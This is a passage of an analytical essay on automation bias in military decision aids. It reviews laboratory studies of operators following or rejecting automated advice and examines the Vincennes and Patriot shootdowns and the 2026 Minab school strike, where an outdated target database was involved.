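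Trained pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false message that an engine was on fire. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, though they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer. In a study by other researchers, 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of pilots who used paper checklists.

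### Why people miss more errors from reliable aids

People are more likely to miss an aid's errors if the aid is usually right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review of automation bias research by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that participants made this mistake significantly more often with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

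One likely reason is that checking a reliable aid rarely reveals an error. An operator finds an error about once in every five checks if the aid is wrong 20 per cent of the time, but only about once in every hundred if it is wrong 1 per cent of the time. In the second case, the operator may well stop checking before finding one.

Whether a more accurate aid lets more errors through depends on how far checking declines relative to the gain in accuracy. Suppose an aid is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and the operator checks 80 per cent of its outputs, so on average two errors get through. A better aid is wrong in only five cases, but the operator trusts it more and checks only 20 per cent, so four errors get through. If the better aid were wrong in only two cases, 1.6 errors would get through, fewer than with the original aid, even though the operator would miss a much larger share of them.

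The effect of wrong advice also depends on the kind of help an aid gives. In 2007, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman tested 18 people on a simulated command task that involved matching weapons to targets. Some versions of the aid only organised the relevant information, while others recommended a decision. Reliable automation made the participants faster. When the more reliable of two aids was wrong, accuracy fell further with the versions that recommended a decision. When the less reliable aid was wrong, both kinds reduced accuracy. A person who receives a list of distances still has to compare them and may notice that one looks odd, but a recommendation lets them skip the comparison. The sample was small, but the task closely resembles the step in Maven where software ranks weapons for a target.

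Experienced professionals have the same problem. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than without it. Their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. They also felt more confident about working without the automation when it was imperfect than when it was reliable, so they did notice a difference. Weak evidence suggested that automation prone to misses did more harm than automation prone to false alarms.

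Experimenters have to decide how much experience participants should have with an aid before it fails. In Wickens, Clegg and colleagues' *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, the aid works many times before its first failure, when it gives either wrong advice or none. This is closer to everyday use than a test in which a new aid gives participants bad advice within minutes.

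Lyell and Coiera also pointed to the effort needed to verify advice. Earlier research had mostly linked automation bias to people doing several tasks at once. In the flight simulator, students could check a prompt by glancing at a gauge, but they still followed most of the wrong prompts. The joystick task may partly explain this, since it required constant attention. Yet the aid did not improve their performance on that task, and students with the aid found the work no easier than students without it did.

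Checking a target can require another drone flight, a call to a liaison office or a search in a database that the targeting software does not read. Fragmented information therefore makes the software's mistakes both more likely and harder for the operator to discover, for example when the record that a building is now a clinic sits in an unconnected system.

A check is worth making if

chance of an error × harm from the error > cost of the check

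Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a recommended target is wrong, and commanders consider a wrongful strike as bad as losing 10,000 minutes of staff time. A check that would certainly reveal the error is then worth up to 100 minutes. Killing civilians is much worse than losing 10,000 minutes of staff time, so long checks are worthwhile even on very reliable advice. But an operator with 50 targets waiting notices the lost minutes immediately and may never learn that a strike killed civilians.

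### When two sources conflict

People may follow a wrong prompt despite better evidence because they never look at that evidence, or because they look at it but give the computer's advice too much weight. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls the first "weak" automation bias and the second "strong". The remedy depends on the type, because putting the contrary evidence on the screen helps only if people would take it seriously.

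Skitka tested these explanations by making sure participants knew about both sources. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft and hearing a loud bang. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Skitka told the students how reliable each source was (50, 80 or 90 per cent) and asked which engine they would shut down. Each student answered 18 versions of the question.

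Skitka scored each choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group had no preference for the computer. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable and divided about evenly when the two were equal. Individually, though, some students regularly favoured the computer and others the gauges. In a second study, 69 students considered a car whose computer and gauges disagreed over an engine fault, and their average score was −0.01.

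Skitka concluded that the students in the flight simulator had probably failed to check their instruments, which would make their errors the weak kind. But these later studies had no joystick, time limit or real consequences, and they told participants exactly how reliable each source was, so they do not show that people under pressure would weigh conflicting evidence equally well.

These experiments do suggest that merging reports into a single picture can take away a decision that people could make sensibly. An operator who sees two conflicting reports and how often each source is right is in much the same position as the students with the two engines. An operator who sees only the label "launcher" is worse off than the students in the simulator, who could have looked at the gauges.

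### Second crew members and training

Armed forces often rely on a second person to catch the first person's mistakes. In another experiment with the flight simulator, Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 two-person crews. Both crew members were responsible for watching the instruments, but the co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems.

Across all groups, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong prompts. Having a second crew member did not significantly change either figure. The experiment may have been too small to detect a small benefit, and a co-pilot with no arithmetic to do might have helped more.

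Skitka also compared three kinds of training.

| What the participants learned | Wrong prompts followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's prompts | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid's prompts | 3.31 |
| People tend to over-rely on such aids, in two specific ways, and how to avoid it | 2.59 |

Only the training about automation bias significantly reduced how often participants followed wrong prompts, and participants who received it still followed 43 per cent of them. None of the training reduced the number of missed events, and adding the word "Verify" to every prompt had no measurable effect on either kind of error. It may be easier to teach people to question prompts than to keep watching for events when no prompt appears.

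### AI knowledge and reliance in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a much larger and more varied group on a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they represented urban adults.

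The participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's.

1. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.
2. In each of ten further rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft with some of its features partly or completely hidden.
3. A "team member" then usually offered an identification. This was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, with either "extensive testing and training" or testing and training still under way. In some rounds no advice came.
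4. Participants who received advice could keep their first answer or change it.

The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right or wrong. Their main measure was how often people switched answers after receiving the advice. People switched 23 per cent of the time.

The researchers measured each person's background in AI by combining familiarity (such as hearing about AI from friends or the news), experience (programming and using AI applications) and knowledge (two quiz questions). Only 25 people got full marks on the quiz. The table shows how often the researchers' statistical model predicts that people would switch after AI advice, with other characteristics held at their averages.

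| Measure | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |

People with a little background in AI switched more often than people with none, and those with the most background generally switched least. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. They describe people with the least background as averse to algorithms, those in the middle as prone to automation bias, and those with the most as better balanced.

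The switching rates alone do not prove this, because they count changes to right answers as well as changes to wrong ones. A rate of 25 per cent could mean too much reliance or too little. Their figures for how often a switch corrected a mistake are more informative. Among people who did badly in practice, about half of the switches made by those with the least AI background corrected a mistake, and the rest introduced one. For those with the most background, the share of corrections was nearly 70 per cent.

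The location of the peak is also uncertain. In the raw averages, switching peaked at a background score of about 0.2, close to the typical participant's. The fitted model's coefficients put the peak at about 0.42, higher than three-quarters of participants scored. Few people scored near the top of the scale, so the 16 per cent depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. These results suggest that a short AI course might increase an operator's reliance if it moved them from the bottom of the scale to the middle. But the study compared different people and did not train anyone, so it cannot show what a course would do.

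Ability and difficulty had clearer effects. People who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points. Both results are partly sensible, since people have more reason to take advice when they are unsure. The average participant identified only 53 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly (2.65 of five), barely better than chance. It is reasonable for someone that inaccurate to follow an algorithm with "extensive testing and training", even if the advice turns out to be wrong.

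Participants switched most often when the adviser was described as a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was described as still in testing, they switched more often for an AI than for a person. Testing mattered little to participants with below-average trust in AI and considerably more to those with above-average trust.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The average age in both groups was about 22.

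The researchers counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). In another analysis, which adjusted for practice score, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, the rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

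The two pairs of figures are compatible because they have different denominators. The lower pair gives errors as a share of a total that includes trials with correct advice, while the higher pair covers only trials with wrong advice. About half of the advice was wrong, so halving the lower pair's denominators gives 7.8 and 18.0 per cent, almost the same as the adjusted rates. The higher pair is the better guide to what happens when an aid is wrong.

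Those rates understate how often wrong advice changes a right answer into a wrong one. Some participants had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI recommended it, so they could not switch to it. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent. If their first answers in the later rounds were equally accurate, wrong advice changed about 10 per cent of the cadets' right answers and 35 per cent of the public's. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit and no hidden information.

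The groups differ substantially on any of these measures, but the cause is less clear. Kahn and colleagues point to West Point's military education and its teaching about AI, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove the connection. The cadets had more background in AI, but in the adjusted analysis neither AI background nor practice score significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. Cadets still had about 60 per cent lower odds of following it. Selection, motivation or a habit of sticking to decisions could explain some of that difference.

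The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how much testing the adviser had undergone. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent for one still in testing, while the public switched in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as these, so the figures are more useful for comparing advisers than as absolute rates. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the well-tested advisers in the experiment were no more accurate than the others. The cadets responded sensibly to what the researchers told them, but a false claim that a tool was well tested would probably have influenced them more than it would have influenced the public.

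Several other features limit what the comparison can show about operators in war:

- The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widespread. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology, but attitudes to AI advice may have changed.
- The cadets were all from one American institution, while the public came from nine countries. About 28 per cent of the cadets were women, compared with 57 per cent of the public.
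- Participation was voluntary, and 45 per cent of the cadets whom the researchers contacted completed the survey.
- The experiment could measure only errors of commission. When no advice came, participants had no chance to change their answers, so the researchers could not test whether people miss what an aid fails to flag.
- Cadets are students, and they had not spent months working with one system.

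### How often people reject good advice

Algorithm aversion can be as dangerous as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected correct data from the ship's combat system in 1988. Among their own participants, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and members of the public did so in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

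The 45 per cent figure may not measure rejection. According to the paper, the analysis covers only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of trials suggests that it covers all easier rounds with AI advice. The 236 cadets completed five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of all rounds. That implies about 520 easier rounds with advice, close to the 516 trials analysed. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580, close to the reported 1,592. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of these trials. The appendix does not settle the question.

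The figure may therefore include people who already agreed with the correct advice. If a cadet identifies an aircraft as friendly, learns that the AI agrees and keeps the answer, the cadet has not rejected the advice. But counting every unchanged answer as a rejection would classify the cadet as averse to algorithms.

Counting every unchanged answer as a rejection can greatly overstate how often people reject correct advice. Suppose participants receive correct advice in 100 trials and have already given the right answer in 77 of them. In the other 23, they accept the advice 12 times and reject it 11 times, so the true rejection rate is 11 out of 23, or 48 per cent. Counting all the unchanged answers gives 88 out of 100. The cadets' reported total of 229 is about 89 per cent of the trials in which they would have received correct advice.

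Until the researchers separate people who rejected the advice from people who already agreed with it, the study gives little reason to think that aversion is the bigger problem. It also cannot establish that cadets and the public are equally averse. The cadets probably gave more right answers at the start, so a larger share of their apparent rejections would actually be agreement, which could hide a real difference. Even a count that excluded agreement would include people who kept an answer because they were sure of it, whatever they thought of algorithms.

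The counts of 20 and 143 errors avoid this problem because they include only cases in which people changed their answers to match wrong advice.

### Stated trust and actual reliance

Surveys of military personnel often ask what they think of AI instead of testing what they do with it. In *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025), Paul Lushenko used a conjoint experiment to study what makes US officers trust AI. In this kind of survey, respondents judge hypothetical tools whose features vary at random, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects their answers. Kahn and colleagues report that participants in this study and in an earlier study of cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI".

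Because such a survey varies features at random, it is good evidence of which ones officers say they value, but it does not show whether they would notice a wrong label during a busy shift. The pilots who shut down an engine because of a single message knew, and later wrote, that one message was not enough. The students in the flight simulator rated their aid as less reliable than it was, yet followed most of its wrong prompts.

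The West Point results show a similar gap between general attitudes and behaviour. The cadets' average score on a scale of trust in AI was slightly higher than the public's (0.61 compared with 0.59), but they followed wrong advice less than half as often. Their answers to particular questions fit their behaviour better. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than people, by 7 percentage points, while more of the public agreed than disagreed, by 27 points. The trust scale did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice. To find out whether its operators rely too much on a decision aid, an armed force would need to insert known errors into realistic exercises and record how many the operators catch.

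## Inquiries into two earlier systems, Aegis in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Unlike laboratory volunteers, the crews in military accident inquiries often believed they were under attack, and investigators may have second-by-second recordings of what the equipment detected. But inquiries mostly examine cases that ended badly, and investigators who already know that an aircraft was harmless may think the evidence was clearer than it was.

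The best-known military cases involve two air defence systems. The US Navy's Aegis shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the US Army's Patriot shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. Engineers wrote the rules for both systems by hand, without machine learning, so these cases reveal little about how a neural network misclassifies an image. But both systems had to match signals to the right aircraft and present the result to people with minutes to decide, as tools like Maven do now.

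### Seven minutes aboard the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian military. Seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. In the table, times are GMT and distances are in nautical miles.

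| Time | What the ship's computers recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, 900 feet | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet; its track number changes from 4474 to 4131 | Operators continue to follow the track |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military signal and a possible F-14 fighter |
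| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship reports an approaching F-14 to headquarters; one officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers holds his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, an operator begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 12,400 feet, still climbing | Rogers turns the firing key |
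| 06:54:43 | A missile hits at 13,500 feet; speed 383 knots | The ship later reports 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots |

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas in late June, and intelligence reports warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. Under standing orders, ships also had to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", so Flight 655 had that label before anyone had assessed it.

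The airport's traffic, however, suggested that the aircraft was civilian. The Department of Defense report lists one F-14 patrol a day from Bandar Abbas over the previous eight days, and ten civilian flights scheduled for 3 July. On these figures alone, the odds were ten to one that a departing aircraft was civilian. Even if the gun battle made an F-14 ten times as likely as usual, the odds would have been about even. This estimate leaves out Iran's other military aircraft, but it shows how much the identification depended on the evidence that came next.

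Much of that evidence was of little use for telling a fighter from an airliner. An Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots, and Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400. The aircraft also did not respond to repeated radio warnings, but the Navy's own briefing for arriving ships said that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military distress channel. Fogarty concluded that the pilot was probably not listening to the civilian channel either, because he was busy with take-off and air traffic control. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

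The crew had checked the airline timetable, but Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late. Recent experience may also have misled them. In the month before, US ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft, 125 of them Iranian military and two commercial. Ships challenge aircraft that already look suspicious, so these figures are a poor guide to overall traffic. More than 1,700 commercial flights passed through the region's Oman control centre in a single week that July.

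### A military signal from the wrong place

A warship queries an approaching aircraft by radio, and the aircraft's transponder replies with a code. This exchange is called identification friend or foe (IFF). Civilian and military aircraft can both reply in Mode III, while Mode II is for military use. Flight 655 sent a Mode III code throughout, but the ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s and announced it over the internal voice network.

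The IFF signal may well have been real. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but his separate IFF display accepted replies only from a set distance, and this setting did not move with the aircraft. For almost 90 seconds, the display was probably still set to the area around the airport. Radio signals traveled unusually far in that day's weather, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

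This was an error in data association that the ship's main computer did not make. The computer attached every IFF reply to a particular track and never recorded a Mode II reply from Flight 655. After the supervisor's announcement, another operator queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III. But someone had already tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen, and the tag didn't show that it was based on a brief reading from one console.

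### Why the crew reported a descent

Rogers's large screen showed positions and courses but not altitude, which appeared only on small read-outs at individual consoles, so he depended on spoken reports. When an operator called out that the aircraft was descending, the captain's air-warfare adviser passed this on without checking the read-out in front of him. The adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but the reviewers could not establish that they had concluded this independently, and they may have been repeating one man's mistake.

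Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the testimony differed from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the operator was so sure he was watching an attack that he unconsciously altered the data to fit. The theory is plausible, but they arrived after the hearings had closed and had no way to test it.

Fogarty also raised a simpler possibility, that someone confused range with altitude. As the aircraft approached, its range fell from 11 miles to 10 and then 9. A listener who took these numbers for thousands of feet would have heard a descent of 1,000 feet per mile. One reviewer gives the same figure for the descent the operator reported. The match doesn't prove that this confusion occurred, but the explanation requires no unusual psychology.

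Some of the testimony was probably wrong. Several people remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, but the airliner passed through that altitude about half a minute after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

The reassigned track number is another possible explanation. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, numbered it 4131. The Vincennes's software correctly recognised that both numbers referred to the same aircraft and kept 4131. Three minutes later a British ship, HMS Manchester, joined the data link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone aboard the Vincennes who looked up the airliner by its old number would have seen the strike aircraft's speed and altitude.

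The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* says that this happened, and that when Rogers asked about 4474 he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the other aircraft. The tapes partly support this account. At 06:52 an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, when its speed was 448 knots. That is close to the 445 knots that the ship later reported for the airliner, whose recorded speed before the missile hit was never much above 385.

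Other evidence fits this explanation less well. Track 4474 dropped out of the ship's system about 40 seconds after the operator selected it, apparently before reports of a descent began to reach Rogers. The inquiry's timeline also omits his question about 4474. Fogarty concluded that no "track crossover" had occurred, but he meant that 4131 had never referred to two aircraft at once, which does not rule out a person using an outdated number. The confusion may account better for the speed the crew remembered than for the final altitude reports.

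### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Later writers often say that Aegis identified the aircraft correctly and the crew overruled it. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write that the system "identified the aircraft in question as a civilian aircraft". Kahn and colleagues repeat the claim in their study of West Point cadets and use the case as an example of algorithm aversion.

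According to the official report of the 1988 inquiry, Aegis recorded the aircraft's position, speed, altitude and Mode III code, all consistent with an airliner. But people had entered its identification in the system as "unknown, assumed enemy" and then as "F-14". The system's automatic labelling rule applied only to objects flying at 1,150 knots or more. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft".

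The recorded data did not prove that the aircraft was civilian. The ship's radar could not show an aircraft's size, and Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III and followed civilian routes. The data did contradict the claims that the aircraft had sent a military signal and that it was descending. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. That is a serious criticism of how the information reached Rogers, but the case is not an example of algorithm aversion, because Aegis never advised the crew that the aircraft was civilian.

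### What the inquiry could not settle

The tapes changed the public account of the shootdown. Crowe had first said that the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its usual air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Fogarty's report contradicted him on all three points. Several witnesses sincerely reported a descent, but the tapes showed that it never happened.

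Investigators could use the recordings to reconstruct which buttons most operators had pressed, but not the actions at the most important consoles, those of Rogers and his two senior advisers. The inquiry also lacked the airliner's flight recorders.

Officers who agreed on the facts disagreed about what had caused the decision. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that this one report was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, silent and possibly hostile.

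The investigators also belonged to the organisation they were investigating. Fogarty worked for Central Command, and a force under that command had issued the order to treat all aircraft from Iran as assumed enemies. Crist later moved to correct that order. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for Aegis's reputation, and that leaked findings blamed its operators instead. But the full report also criticises the design, and recommends making altitude available on the large screen and finding a way for the IFF setting to follow the selected aircraft.

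### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

Patriot's software classified objects by comparing their flight and signals with rules for each kind of threat. As the Tornado descended towards its base, it matched the rule for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, considered the rule far too broad because it covered such missiles from around the world instead of concentrating on the threat from Iraq.

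IFF should have prevented the mistake, but the Tornado did not reply. The board thought that the aircraft's IFF equipment had probably failed without warning the crew. The battery had also not loaded the codes for one of the two IFF modes it could have used. Missiles have no transponders, so the lack of a reply made it hard for the software to distinguish a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder from a missile.

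The Patriot crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board believed that seeing it would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. They had about a minute to decide. The board found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But their training had taught them to fire early and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

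In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that it found a chain of failures, "some human and some machine", and criticised the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. The board also cited poor identification friend or foe (IFF) performance and how little Patriot units knew about the wider air situation.

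It counted about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine engagements of ballistic missiles. A classifier that correctly flagged all nine but mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would raise about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong.

The same figures give different accident rates depending on whether they are measured per flight or per engagement. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights, but two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft, and the other nine were against missiles. A pilot deciding whether the sky is safe needs the rate per flight, while an operator deciding whether to trust a "missile" label needs something closer to the rate per engagement.

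Patriot had several operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the software identified and ranked threats, and a person had to order each launch. In automatic mode, it fired by itself unless a person stopped it. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default, mainly because ballistic missiles leave little time to respond. But according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, at least one of the 2003 incidents occurred in semi-automatic mode, after an operator confirmed a launch against a misidentified track.

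The F/A-18 case seems to have been different. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a battery tracking what looked like a ballistic missile. Headquarters told the crew to ready the launchers, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as they did. By this account, the crew never confirmed the target and may not have realised that readying the launchers would cause the system to fire.

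### Overriding the data and accepting the label

The common contrast between the two failures, that people overrode Aegis but obeyed Patriot, is too simple. The error on the Vincennes began when an operator accepted a reading from his IFF display. The crew later disregarded the altitude data, but the captain's adviser had not looked at the read-out, so he did not deliberately reject it.

The table compares the Vincennes with the Tornado, the better documented of the two Patriot cases.

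| | Vincennes | Patriot and the Tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the wrong label | A person | The software |
| Evidence against it | On consoles in the same room | Mostly with other units |
| Time to decide | Under four minutes after the captain learned of the aircraft | About one minute |
| Standing instruction | Assume that aircraft from Iran are hostile | Trust the system and fire early |

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed wrong automated advice, so "automation bias" describes what they did. It explains their decision only if they gave the software more weight than the evidence justified, and would have acted differently had the same evidence come from another source. An inquiry, which examines only one crew and one outcome, can't test this the way an experiment with a control group can.

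The crew might have fired even without any special faith in computers, because they saw an object flying towards them on a path that fitted a missile, it did not answer, and they had a minute to act. It may have been the Army that trusted the system too much, when it set a broad rule, sent the battery forward without its communications equipment and trained the crew to respond quickly. Researchers whom Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite describe a culture of "trusting the system without question". Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged this, although independent analysts later disputed how many missiles it had hit.

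The distinction affects the remedy. If the operators trusted the software too readily, training them to question it could help. If they lacked the information to judge when to doubt it, the same training might only make them hesitate before a real missile. In that case, they would have needed a narrower rule, working IFF or a link to units that could recognise the Tornado.

Expectation explains more of the Vincennes case. The crew had heard warnings about F-14s, and one false signal seemed to confirm them. Doctrine made hostile the default label until the aircraft was shown to be harmless. The system's design also contributed, because the main screen didn't show altitude and the IFF setting stayed on the airport after the aircraft had left. These explanations are compatible. Without the false signal, the warnings might not have been enough to convince the crew, and Rogers might have noticed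 that the reports were wrong if the main screen had shown altitude.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that the cases differed partly because the Navy leaned towards human decisions and the Army towards automated ones, and that neither approach eliminated the risk. This is reasonable, but a comparison of a few accidents can't separate the effect of service culture from that of the kind of threat, the time available or the 15 years between the cases. Part of their evidence for the Navy's scepticism towards its equipment is a training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes fired. Under the same manual, crews must assume an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and it does not give the right IFF reply.

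The closest comparison is with the crew of the Sides, which was tracking the same airliner with less advanced equipment. Its captain, David Carlson, correctly judged that the airliner was not a threat, partly because it was climbing and sent out no radar signals like an F-14's. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* says that to him the track "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". The comparison is imperfect because the airliner was not heading for the Sides and his ship was not in the gun battle.

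Carlson did not pass on his assessment. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he assumed that the Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had a better picture than he did.

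## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city of about 76,000 people in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Less than two weeks later, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) attributed it to a US "targeting error". The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so outsiders have no record comparable to the data tapes from the Vincennes. They rely mainly on anonymous officials for accounts of events inside Central Command.

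The fullest account of the inquiry is a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026, for which reporters spoke to more than two dozen current and former US officials. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises it, and The New Indian Express and Outlook India repeat its main findings. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits similar findings to the Los Angeles Times, but mentions that the agency in charge of the target database replied to Bloomberg, so the Los Angeles Times probably reprinted a Bloomberg story. All four articles may therefore rely on Bloomberg's reporting.

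| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | Walls and separate entrances divide the school from a military base | Satellite images |
| 2018 | The school has painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | Satellite image |
| 2019 | An analyst records changes at the site in a tool with no link to the target database | Unnamed officials |
| Early 2026 | The database still lists the site as military | Unnamed officials |
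| Late February 2026 | Staff assess more than 1,000 possible targets within days | Unnamed officials |
| 28 February 2026 | Missiles hit the school and other buildings | Satellite images, video, missile fragments |
| By June 2026 | The US says the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base | Official statement |

The claim that the 2019 note would have saved the school is an inference. Military experts say planners would have removed a known school from the list, but reviewers with little time might not have read the note.

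### A school beside a Revolutionary Guard base

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes the school as one of more than 30 with the same name, set up for families with close ties to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils had parents who worked at the base, and others came from local families.

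*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall between the school and the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg reported that the walls and entrances were completed in 2017. The dates are compatible, because a satellite image shows only that a wall was standing by the day the image was taken.

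Information about the school was also public. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor.

People still disagree about how separate the school was from the military base. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the school stood on an active cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. AP studied images and maps and placed the school and the base inside the same walled compound. Both descriptions fit the satellite evidence if an inner wall divided the school from a base that was still in use.

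The nature of the database error depends on what the military label covered. In NDTV's summary it covered the compound, whereas The Decoder describes a label on the building. If the entry covered the whole compound, an analyst who rechecked it might have found a working base and correctly kept the label, even though it was wrong for one building inside the wall. In that case, a recent date on the entry would not have prevented the error. Planners would have needed a separate label for each building they meant to hit.

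### The 2019 note and an ageing target database

The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. Somebody also had to enter the correction in the database for it to take effect, and nobody did. According to The Decoder, analysts reviewed the building several times without updating the entry.

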